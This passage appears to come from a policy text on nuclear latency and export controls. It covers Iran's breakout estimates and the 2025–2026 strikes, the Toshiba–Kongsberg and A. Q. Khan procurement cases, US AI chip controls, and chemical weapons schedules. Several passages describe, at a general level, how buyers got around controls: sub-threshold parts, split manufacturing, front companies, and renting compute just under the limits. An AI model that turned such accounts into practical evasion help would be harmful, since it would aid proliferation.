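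Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025), in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, estimated Iran's installed capacity in February 2025 at about 58,800 SWU a year, enough to make material for eleven bombs annually even from natural uranium. They also show how much output depends on the enrichment of the feed. In December 2024, two cascades at Fordow that had been making 60 percent enriched uranium from 5 percent feed switched to 20 percent feed, and their output rose nearly sevenfold, from 4.6 to 31.9 kilograms a month. Iran could not sustain this rate indefinitely, because its plants were using 112 kilograms of 20 percent enriched uranium a month and making only 12, but it had enough to continue for about six months.

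Fortune (2025), citing an IAEA document, reported that Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 percent grew from 274.8 kilograms in February 2025 to 408.6 kilograms on May 17. The agency later calculated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms just before the June attacks. Goldston estimates that producing that stock took about 55,330 separative work units (SWU), the standard measure of enrichment effort, and that bringing all of it to 90 percent would take only 564 more, yielding enough for nine weapons.

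### The strikes and the loss of inspection

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on June 13, but Israel attacked Iran that morning. The United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on June 21. The Institute for Science and International Security, Albright's think tank, concluded that the strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at those plants, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025).

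Most of the uranium stockpile was in gas cylinders about the size of scuba tanks. Some of these were in tunnels at Isfahan too deep for the largest American conventional bomb, so the American strikes there collapsed the entrances instead. Inspectors had visited regularly before the war and last verified Fordow's enrichment capacity on May 28 (IAEA, 2025). After the war, Iran shut them out of the bombed sites, and they have not seen the uranium since.

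A second US and Israeli campaign began on February 28, 2026, and paused with a truce in April. It struck mostly conventional military targets, though Israel hit several nuclear facilities. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026), the IAEA stopped all verification in Iran after the campaign began. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power reactor in September 2026, but Iran still kept them out of the bombed sites. That month the agency's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*.

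Estimates of where the uranium is rest on inference. IAEA chief Rafael Grossi said in March that a little over 200 kilograms was underground at Isfahan. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites a higher estimate of 265 to 287 kilograms from Albright's institute, which puts up to 80 more at Fordow and the rest at Natanz. American intelligence agencies reportedly believe Iran can still reach the material at Isfahan through a narrow opening, though the agencies are watching the site. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report of November 13 in which the IAEA admits it does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

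### Why the estimates differ

Before June 2025, experts with access to the same IAEA reports published breakout times ranging from zero to twelve days. The estimates differed partly because the stockpile kept changing. The Algemeiner's *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days* (2023) reports the institute's estimate of twelve days for September 2023. By early 2025 the institute's estimate was under a week, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency agreed that May. But Albright and colleagues also put the "formal" breakout time at zero, because about 40 kilograms of 60 percent uranium would be enough for a crude device without further enrichment. The Arms Control Association accepts that this is possible but thinks Iran would be unlikely to build such a device.

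Breakout time also depends on the choice of tails. In their early 2025 estimate, Albright and colleagues assume that Fordow would leave tails of 5 percent, which Iran could reuse. They estimate that the plant would turn Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium into 174 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in a little over three weeks. The formula gives about 24 days. With tails of 20 percent, the same machines would finish in about 15 days but make only 154 kilograms. Both results are valid, because the choice of tails is a tradeoff between saving uranium and saving time. Analysts also differ on how much uranium a bomb needs. The institute counts 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium per weapon, while a significant quantity is 27.8 kilograms.

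Estimates of the time to a usable weapon vary far more, because weaponization has no equivalent of the SWU. In 2022 a State Department official estimated about a year. General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, told Congress in 2023 that it would take several months, but gave no assumptions. Albright and colleagues thought that Iran could test a device or deploy a crude weapon within six months of deciding to, but would need two years to rebuild the infrastructure for producing missile warheads in series. The estimates differ partly because they describe different weapons. They also depend on what Iranian scientists remember from a program that American intelligence agencies believe stopped in 2003.

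Since the strikes, disagreement about what a "setback" means has made the problem worse. An early Defense Intelligence Agency report estimated a setback of months, the Pentagon later said one to two years, and Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard said Iran would need years to rebuild its three main sites. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* points out that Iran does not need to rebuild all three to make a bomb. A small hidden plant with surviving centrifuges and some of the uranium enriched to 60 percent would be enough, and if Iran already had one, breakout could take only weeks. Nobody outside Iran can rule this out, because the IAEA has been unable since February 2021 to count the centrifuges Iran makes.

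In May 2026, US intelligence estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a complete weapon, according to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. The estimate had been three to six months before the June 2025 strikes, and the second campaign did not change the longer estimate. Albright's institute was more optimistic about the damage, judging that the destruction of facilities and the killing of key personnel had dealt weaponization a major setback (Vilches Arguello, 2026, *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*). Albright argues that although nobody can bomb knowledge, practical know-how "certainly can be destroyed". The intelligence estimate gives more weight to the surviving uranium. By October the Congressional Research Service was describing the weaponization timeline as unclear, which seems the most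 defensible position while inspectors are absent.

### Whether latency protects a state

A state might want latency itself, to get some of the benefits of a bomb without breaking the treaty. Political scientists have used statistics to test whether latency brings such benefits. *Almost Nuclear* (2015), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach, introduced a dataset of enrichment and reprocessing plants worldwide from 1939 to 2012. Its first analysis suggested that states with such plants were less likely to become targets of military disputes. But *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), by Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark, found few of the security benefits associated with actual weapons.

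The disagreement is hard to settle with data on which states own enrichment plants. Those states include Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, which are rich and have American protection, so they might have avoided attack anyway. The data also understate the difference between a small laboratory and a large industrial site, and are a poor guide to breakout time.

Tristan Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* (2023) argues that more nuclear capacity does not always give a state more bargaining power. To win concessions in return for restraint, a state must be able to threaten to build a bomb and also promise convincingly that it won't. The threat isn't credible if the state has too little capacity, and the promise isn't credible if it has too much. Fuhrmann's *Influence Without Arms* (2024) finds that latency can deter attacks and bring influence but can also provoke conflict and arms races. *Targeting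 Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, finds that governments were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, another state's nuclear facilities if the two states had a history of violent conflict or the state with the facilities was highly autocratic.

Iran fits much of this. In 2015 it accepted limits on a moderate capacity in exchange for sanctions relief, and ten years later a much larger capacity did not deter two nuclear-armed opponents from bombing it. The two periods aren't fully comparable, because the United States had abandoned the 2015 deal while Iran was still complying. Iran's stockpile of 60 percent enriched uranium still has some bargaining value. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said in March 2026 that Iran had offered to dilute it, which Goldston considers a serious concession. Replacing the enrichment work in the stockpile would take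 about 15 months, even with every centrifuge that was enriching uranium in February 2025.

### What breakout time leaves out

Breakout time measures what a state could do, whatever its leaders intend. The US estimate for Iran stood at about a week from March 2022 until the strikes of June 2025, yet US intelligence agencies saw no decision to build a bomb in that period, and in 2025 they assessed that Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon". *The Iran Threat Geiger Counter*, from Albright's Institute for Science and International Security, adds scores for hostile actions, hostile rhetoric, secrecy and weaponization to those for breakout time and other sensitive capabilities, in an attempt to account for intent. In one edition, breakout time supplied 30 of 157 points. But adding the scores means that hostile rhetoric can offset a longer breakout time, and there is no physical basis for deciding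 how many points rhetoric deserves.

Breakout time also leaves out secret plants, which is a more serious omission. The one-year target assumed that Iran would use its declared facilities, although the US government thought it was more likely to use covert ones. The April version of the Congressional Research Service report concludes from this that breakout "does not accurately measure" Iran's weapons capability, and quotes a State Department official who called the timeline "an important political yardstick" for judging the deal. Still, negotiators could limit the declared plants, and closing off that route had value as long as inspectors were also looking for others. A long breakout time at known sites is not proof of safety, particularly after a state has stopped declaring its centrifuges.

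By 2025, breakout time also measured only the smaller part of the work left to build a weapon. Enriching enough uranium for a weapon would take days, while weaponization would take months and be harder for outsiders to see. Inspectors had regular access to the enrichment plants and would probably have noticed a breakout, so the short time was less alarming than it sounded. However, a week leaves governments very little time to agree on a response, even if detection is certain.

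A short breakout time gives an opponent a reason to attack before any breakout begins. When Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu announced the strikes on June 13, 2025, he said that Iran could produce nuclear weapons "in a very short time", possibly within months. The Arms Control Association notes that this was a long-standing estimate and that he cited no evidence of a decision to build one. The timeline cannot have been Israel's only motive, but it helped make Iran's capacity to build a weapon sound like an imminent threat. The attack lengthened the estimated time to a weapon by roughly six months, but it also ended the inspections that had made the earlier estimates trustworthy.

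Iran now argues that monitoring cannot resume while the United States threatens its nuclear sites, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). In mid-November a former adviser to the supreme leader suggested enriching uranium to 90 percent for propulsion. Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* found no verified evidence that Iran had used the gap in inspections to move towards a weapon. Later that month Trump said Pickaxe Mountain, a deep tunnel site near Natanz, would be the target if the United States attacked again, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pickaxe Mountain will be target if US strikes Iran again*. Iran has described the site as a future centrifuge assembly plant. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* (2026) noted in March that the IAEA had never had access to it.

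## Export controls on machine tools and chipmaking equipment

Making centrifuge parts requires lathes and milling machines that cut metal to within a few thousandths of a millimeter. Factories that make jet engines and hip implants need the same machines. Inspectors cannot track these machines as they track uranium, because there are too many and nearly all are used for harmless work. Governments mostly rely instead on export controls, which require a seller to get permission before certain goods leave the country. They now also apply export controls to advanced computer chips and the machines that make them.

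### How an export control works

Export controls start with a list of goods. The *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025), for example, sorts dual-use goods into numbered categories, including nuclear equipment (category 0), materials processing (category 2) and electronics (category 3), and sets technical limits for them. Whether a milling machine needs a license depends on how accurately it positions the cutting tool and how many axes it can move along at once, so the lathe in a school workshop is exempt. These limits measure danger only indirectly, but an engineer can check them from a data sheet.

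If a product matches an entry on the control list, the exporter applies for a license and states who will use the product and for what. Officials look into the buyer and then approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. Companies that ship without a license, or lie to get one, risk fines, prison sentences for their staff and a ban on exporting.

*AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) explains that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 puts the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in charge of these controls in the United States. Goods that are not on the bureau's control list can still need a license because of their end use or buyer. BIS names suspect foreign companies on its Entity List. Under the foreign direct product rule, it also claims authority over some goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

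The rules on buyers matter because a weapons program also needs ordinary goods. *Two Plead Guilty in Pakistan Illicit Procurement Case* (Leahy and Stricker, 2018) describes a family business that bought American goods for sanctioned Pakistani organizations in 2012 and 2013. Some of the goods were on the control list, while others needed a license only because of who would receive them. The guilty pleas came in 2018, about five years after the purchases.

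### CoCom and the Toshiba–Kongsberg case

During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated these controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which met in Paris from 1949 to 1994. Its members were most of the NATO countries and Japan, with Australia joining late. They agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear goods and industrial products to keep from the Soviet bloc, and any member could veto another's request for an exception. But CoCom had no treaty or enforcement staff. Each government licensed its own companies and decided whether to punish violations.

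The best-known violation concerned submarine propellers. Navies find submerged submarines mainly by listening for them, and a rough or uneven propeller blade makes more noise. In the early 1980s Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organization with KGB links, sought machines that could cut large propellers more smoothly. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how Tekmashimport approached a small Japanese trading company with a Moscow office, which approached Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba. In April 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four milling machines for $17.4 million. Each was two stories high, weighed over 220 metric tons, could shape a propeller 30 feet across, and controlled nine axes at once. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned manufacturer, supplied the computers and software to run them. A second deal in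 1983 added four five-axis machines for $10.7 million.

CoCom's rules prohibited the sale of machine tools with three or more independent axes, including these machines. Both companies applied to their governments for approval and got it by lying. Toshiba Machine described a simpler two-axis model for a civilian electric-power plant in Leningrad, and Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that its computers were for the simpler model. Toshiba Machine disguised the second batch as drilling machines. All eight machines went to Leningrad. The license officers had no independent way to check what was in the crates or where the machines would be installed.

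It is unclear how the deal came to light. In one account, an employee of the trading company tried to blackmail his colleagues and then contacted CoCom. In another, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and traced the change to the deal. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. The ban cost the company an estimated sum of over $100 million, more than three times the value of the two contracts. Even if the whole price had been profit, the deal would have lost money on average unless the chance of being caught was below about 28 percent. Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company. The main damage to Toshiba itself was to its reputation, especially after a member of the US Congress smashed one of its radios in public.

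The extent of the harm done by the sale is still disputed. Critics alleged that it made Soviet submarines twenty times quieter, and estimates of the cost to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. American officials gave conflicting statements about whether the propellers became quieter before or after the sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. The first two machines were in place by December 1983, but the Soviet navy had already introduced a quieter class of attack submarine, the Victor III, in the late 1970s. Better propellers may have helped make later submarines quieter, but Soviet engineers were clearly working on noise reduction without them.

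Toshiba also argued that the Soviet Union already had French equipment for the same purpose. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* quotes the head of the French manufacturer replying that any irregular sale could only have involved equipment delivered in the 1970s, before his company existed. Toshiba's defense resembles the standard *foreign availability* objection to export controls: if suppliers outside a control regime can sell the same item, the seller loses a sale and the buyer gets the item anyway. France belonged to CoCom, however, so an earlier French sale would have been another leak from inside the regime.

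Later in 1987, American intelligence reports also linked Toshiba to the 1986 sale of a chip assembly line to East Germany and to negotiations for a second, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Computer Technology Sales Are Cited in New Charges*. Washington protested through diplomatic channels and stopped the second deal before delivery. It had this leverage because Japan was an ally with a great deal to lose in American markets. CoCom had no comparable leverage over suppliers outside the alliance.

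### Buying the parts instead of the plant

CoCom's controls targeted communist countries, so they did little to stop Iraq from buying machine tools, special steel and electronics for its secret nuclear program during the 1980s. Western companies, especially German ones, supplied these goods, and much of the trade was legal. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's trigger list did not cover general industrial goods, so the group added a dual-use list in 1992, after inspectors had uncovered the program.

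Entries on the list are hard to write partly because drafters have to consider what a buyer could do to a product after delivery. One example is the entry for maraging steel, a very strong alloy used in some centrifuge rotors. The steel reaches its full strength only after heat treatment, so a limit on its strength at delivery would let a buyer order it untreated and heat-treat it later. The entry therefore covers steel capable of reaching the limit, whether or not it has been treated.

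Pakistan's program had exploited gaps like these since the 1970s. A. Q. Khan, whose stolen Urenco designs started it, knew from his work in the Netherlands which companies made what. His buyers ordered components and materials that fell short of a controlled item, such as steel tubes instead of rotors, and inverters of the kind that textile mills use to run motors at high speed. Britain controlled such inverters only after some had already gone to Pakistan. *Preventing Illegal Exports* explains that this became the usual method because governments had largely stopped selling complete enrichment and reprocessing plants, so countries pursuing weapons looked for parts, drawings and materials and assembled the plants themselves.

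In the mid-1980s Pakistan began moving to a centrifuge that could spin twice as fast, which left Khan with surplus parts for the old design. He began exporting through many of the channels he had used for imports, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). His customers included Iran and Libya. NTI's *AQ Khan Revelations* describes a group of middlemen from Germany, Turkey, Britain and Switzerland, along with Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, who worked from Malaysia.

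For Libya, the Khan network split the manufacturing among roughly half a dozen workshops, choosing each for the parts it could make (Dawn's *Khan network supplied N parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia*). The best known was SCOPE, a Malaysian precision-engineering company. Malaysia belonged to no supplier group and had no strategic trade law, so SCOPE did not need an export license. In 2003 authorities in Italy seized centrifuge parts made by SCOPE from a German ship bound for Libya. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, pointed out that a component could be designed in one country, made in another and shipped through a third. Any licensing office involved would see an unremarkable order for metal parts, and only the seller would know they were for a centrifuge.

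In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every country to have export controls. The resolution addressed the gap in Malaysian law, though many governments have too few trained staff to enforce the controls.

### A weaker successor

CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union, its main target, had dissolved. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996 and now has 42 members. Russia was a founding member, and the arrangement is not directed against any country. Members agree on common lists of conventional weapons and dual-use goods and tell one another about some of the sales they refuse. Unlike CoCom members, they cannot veto one another's exports, so each government decides for itself whether to approve a sale.

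Changes to the Wassenaar control lists require consensus, so since the invasion of Ukraine, Russia has been able to block additions that would hurt it. China has never joined. Wassenaar helps keep definitions consistent across countries, which spares exporters some confusion, but a government that wants to deny technology to a particular rival has to do so outside the arrangement, as the United States did with chips.

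### Why lithography is a chokepoint

A computer chip is a slice of silicon carrying billions of tiny switches, called transistors. *Lithography* is the step that lays out the pattern. A machine shines light through a patterned mask (or reflects light off one) and focuses it onto a light-sensitive coating, and chemicals then etch the pattern into the material below. The factory repeats this for dozens of layers. The narrowest line that one exposure can print is about:

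*line width = k × wavelength / numerical aperture*

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k depends on the process but is around 0.3 in practice. The best older machines use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers and an aperture of 1.35, which gives lines of about 43 nanometers. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers and an aperture of 0.33, which gives lines of about 12 nanometers.

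Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells EUV machines. Each machine's light source hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin with a laser every second, and its mirrors come from a single German supplier, Zeiss. A rival would have to reproduce decades of work at several companies, so stolen drawings would help much less than they did with centrifuges.

However, a factory can use the older machines to print finer lines than one exposure allows by exposing the same layer several times with slightly shifted patterns. Each extra exposure takes time and has to line up almost perfectly with the last, so costs rise and more chips are defective. In 2023 SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, used this method to make an advanced phone processor for Huawei, which showed that a ban on EUV machines alone would not keep China at the 2022 level.

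### The chip rules since 2022

On October 7, 2022, the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued rules requiring a license to sell China the most powerful AI chips or tools for factories making advanced logic or memory chips. American citizens also needed a license to help such factories. Unlike earlier controls on particular Chinese companies, the rules applied to the whole country.

American companies lead in several kinds of chipmaking tools, but major suppliers also include the Netherlands' ASML and Japan's Nikon and Tokyo Electron. Without Dutch and Japanese cooperation, China could have kept buying tools from those companies despite the American rules. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes how the US government worked with both countries to restrict China's access to the equipment. The Netherlands had never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine to China.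 In 2023 it also began to require licenses for exports of the more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, and Japan restricted 23 types of equipment.

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, soon designed chips to avoid the limits, a common problem with rules that rely on proxies. The 2022 rule covered only chips that exceeded thresholds for both computing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia therefore kept the computing power of its A100 chip, slowed the connection and sold the result in China as the A800. BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping the connection test and using *total processing performance* (TPP), which multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was just under a limit of 2,400. The H20 was poor for training large models but good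 for running them.

Policy has gone back and forth since then. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20. *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, criticized the block as a tactic that might buy time but was not a strategy. The administration lifted the block that summer. In December it decided to allow sales of the much stronger H200, arguing that exports would increase American companies' market share while preserving their lead (AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026)). The H200's total processing performance is about 15,800, more than six times the H20's. Chinese companies planning their purchases had to allow for the possibility of another reversal.

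AI Frontiers argues that officials focus on the performance of each chip when they should focus on total computing power. Keeping each chip a generation behind does not limit that total, because a buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, though this is less efficient and uses more electricity. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* likewise treats computing power for advanced AI as the real target of the controls, and chips as a means to it.

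### What the controls have achieved

By late 2026 China was well behind in computing power. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a study from the research group Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's output. Each is about one-seventh as powerful as Nvidia's B300, so Nvidia's output has roughly 25 times the total computing power of Huawei's. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030.

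In Senate testimony supporting the controls, Feith (2026) cites an Institute for Progress estimate of an even larger gap, with Huawei's output at 1 to 2 percent of American production. He adds that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have called the shortage of advanced chips a major constraint.

Epoch AI also compared individual sites. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied satellite images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China. They counted the cooling units on the roofs to estimate that the buildings could use 286 megawatts of power. They combined this with Huawei's chip sales to estimate that the site held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Each 910C is equivalent to 0.76 of an Nvidia H100, so the site equals roughly 81,000 H100s. That is about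 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world.

The error range runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, so the gap is large even at the top of the range. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold a total of about 907,000 910C chips, equal to about 690,000 H100s, or around 60 percent of the capacity of that one American site.

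These figures do not isolate the effect of the controls. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* points to money as a second constraint. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Even under free trade, Chinese companies would presumably have fewer chips than American ones. The production gap is better evidence of the controls' effect than the spending gap, because Somala and Bye can trace it to a specific cause. SMIC cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, without the machines that the controls withhold.

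The effect on finished AI models is smaller. Brookings puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American ones, a much narrower gap than a 25-fold difference in computing power would suggest. Better training methods can make up for some missing hardware, and Chinese companies have had other ways to access American chips.

Chinese firms acquired some of their equipment and parts before the rules took effect or by getting around them. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third, as Chinese factories took delivery while they still could. ASML attributed much of the increase to old orders, but the machines will make chips for years regardless. TSMC also made a large stock of processor parts that reached Huawei through an intermediary before anyone stopped the orders. China could therefore make less entirely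 on its own than Huawei's present output suggests.

Replacing the lithography machines will probably take longest. Somala and Bye doubt that China will build the advanced ones before 2030. Chinese toolmakers have made faster progress with etching and cleaning equipment, where several suppliers already compete and the physics is easier.

### Smuggling and the limits of enforcement

AI chips attract smugglers because a crate of them can be worth millions of dollars and looks like any other computer equipment. The hardware in a single smuggling case is typically worth more than BIS spends on enforcement in a year, according to City Journal, and the administration has asked for a 77 percent increase in the bureau's budget. The magazine argues that chips should report their location, which would let officials check buyers' claims by technical means that the officers who reviewed Toshiba's license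 lacked.

The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that the two companies made $12 billion in deals and that some of the chips may have ended up in China. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary first published in Fortune, values the restricted Nvidia chips now held by Chinese companies and the Chinese military at $10 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that the company had broken no trade laws.

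Officials were slow to act on the suspicion. *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China, recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that a proposal to put Megaspeed on the Entity List stalled for months. The department listed Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia on November 23, 2026, after the story had become a public scandal. Wrubel's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* draws a similar lesson from the Toshiba affair, using it to argue for stronger controls on trade with the Soviet bloc. In both cases the list of prohibited goods was adequate, but governments whose own companies profited from the sales failed to enforce it.

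### When the chips can stay abroad

Chinese companies can use advanced chips without smuggling them into China. A company in Shenzhen, for example, can rent servers in Malaysia, send its data over the internet and download the trained model. American law already required a license to supply advanced chips to companies with headquarters in China, even at sites abroad, but a data center whose owners were based elsewhere could buy the chips and rent out time on them. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese companies had legally obtained as much as a quarter of their computing power this way, above all in Malaysia (Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026)).

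A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, is meant to restrict remote access to advanced chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a significant volume of computing to companies that are based, or have a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license or risk losing access to future exports. The bureau will decide applications case by case.

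The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of TPP, or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each. That is far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips used to train a leading model. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centers, which work together as a single system. The rule also applies if a data center buys chips for permitted customers and later switches to Chinese customers. A Chinese company might still rent just under the limit at each of twenty unconnected sites, for a total equivalent to some 15,000 H100s. Those chips would be awkward for training one large model but would work well for running finished ones.

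The second part of the rule is cruder and requires exporters to get a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, notes that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. Computing for recommendation systems, which online shops and social networks use, is exempt from the controls on remote access. Those systems run on the same chips as other computing, so someone has to check what the customer is doing, and the customer is in a different country from both the data center and the regulator.

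The rule also repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 plan for worldwide chip licensing that the government never enforced. The repeal removes a control on trained model files, which belongs with the law on technical knowledge.

One advantage of renting for the regulator is that the owner of a data center can cut off a tenant the same day, whereas nobody can recall a chip that has reached a warehouse in China. A government could therefore let Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers under supervision and keep the option of ending their access. Rhodium examines this as one possible path for US policy. It depends on providers knowing who their tenants are, and Megaspeed's history suggests that this condition may be hard to meet.

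### Whether controls speed up substitution

China objected the day after the announcement. According to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion": Chinese foreign ministry* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security, interfering with normal trade and exercising "long-arm jurisdiction", and promised measures in response. The complaint about jurisdiction has some substance, since the rule applies to a contract between, say, a Malaysian landlord and a Chinese tenant, whereas CoCom's members had agreed to restrict their own companies.

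The more serious objection, made by Huang and others, is that controls speed up the progress in Chinese chipmaking that they are supposed to prevent. A Chinese company that cannot count on American chips buys from Huawei instead, and Huawei uses the revenue and experience to improve. In September Huawei dropped its plans to sell AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home (Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). This supports both sides, because the controls helped create a captive market for Huawei, but Huawei still cannot make enough chips to supply it.

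Cremean is closer to the critics. The 2018 law requires regulators to consider whether other countries are developing the same technology, how a control would affect American development, and how well it would limit the technology's spread. By those criteria, she judges that controls on AI hardware might have marginal short-term benefits and could be counterproductive overall. The difficulty with the argument is that Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before October 2022. It set up a national chip fund in 2014, and according to Rhodium it is trying to do without American chips even while Washington offers to sell some. The controls can be blamed only for speeding up this effort, and nobody has a good measure of how much they have done so.

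Rhodium's projections allow a rough test. They estimate the ratio of computing power in the United States to computing power Chinese companies can use in 2030, under two American policies and two outcomes for Chinese chip production.

| American policy | Chinese production stays weak | Chinese production scales up |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised renting through American companies | 5 times | 3 times |
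| Strict enforcement, no H200 sales | 17 times | 5 times |

If the critics are entirely right, and strict enforcement makes Chinese production succeed where a softer policy would have left it weak, the American lead is 5 times under either policy. In every other combination, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead. In these projections, Chinese substitution could cancel the benefit of the controls by 2030 but could not reverse it, though the projections leave out lost sales and any Chinese retaliation.

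They also stop around the time Chinese lithography machines might begin to arrive. If China had its own machines, it could expand production without needing export licenses from other countries, and a policy that had sped up their arrival by a few years would look worse than it does in the table.

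## Controls on precursor chemicals and synthetic DNA

Thousands of ordinary companies make or sell the ingredients of drugs and chemical weapons, so no small group of governments can withhold them the way the Netherlands withholds lithography machines. A *precursor* is a chemical that a manufacturer turns into another chemical. Many precursors of nerve agents and methamphetamine also go into products such as pesticides, plastics and cold medicine. Governments mostly leave this trade open but require sellers to identify the buyer, keep a record of the sale and report odd orders, such as one from a new customer who wants to pay cash for far more than its business could use.

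Sellers are well placed to spot suspicious orders because they know what a normal order looks like, and the police usually don't. Sales records help even if the seller suspects nothing, since investigators who find an illegal laboratory can use them to trace its supplies. But a buyer who is turned away by one company can try another, or can invent a respectable customer. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed more than a dozen people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, bought its chemicals through front companies.

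### The chemical lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 member countries. It defines a chemical weapon by purpose, so any toxic chemical counts unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds an amount consistent with that use. Inspectors cannot observe intentions, so the treaty also lists chemicals in three schedules, which determine what governments must declare and which sites inspectors visit.

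| Schedule | Chemicals | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warfare agents and close precursors with little or no peaceful use | A country may hold one metric ton in total, for research, medicine or protection |
| 2 | Other high-risk chemicals that industry does not make in large quantities | Declarations and inspections above set amounts; no trade with non-members |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in large quantities | Declaration of plants making over 30 metric tons a year; non-members must certify the end use |

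Chemicals with more commercial use face looser controls, even if they have killed many people. Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, but it is on Schedule 3 because plastics manufacturers need it. The schedules can also lag behind the weapons. The Novichok nerve agent that poisoned a former Russian spy in England in 2018 was not on any schedule, and members agreed to add that family of agents only in 2019. Using it was still illegal, because the ban covers any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, whether or not it is listed.

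The Australia Group coordinates export licensing for these chemicals through commitments that are not legally binding. It began in 1985, after Iraq had attacked Iran with chemical weapons made partly with precursors from Western companies, and it now has 42 countries and the European Union as members. Members keep common lists of precursors, production equipment and dangerous pathogens. If one member has recently refused a sale, another is supposed to consult it before approving the same sale.

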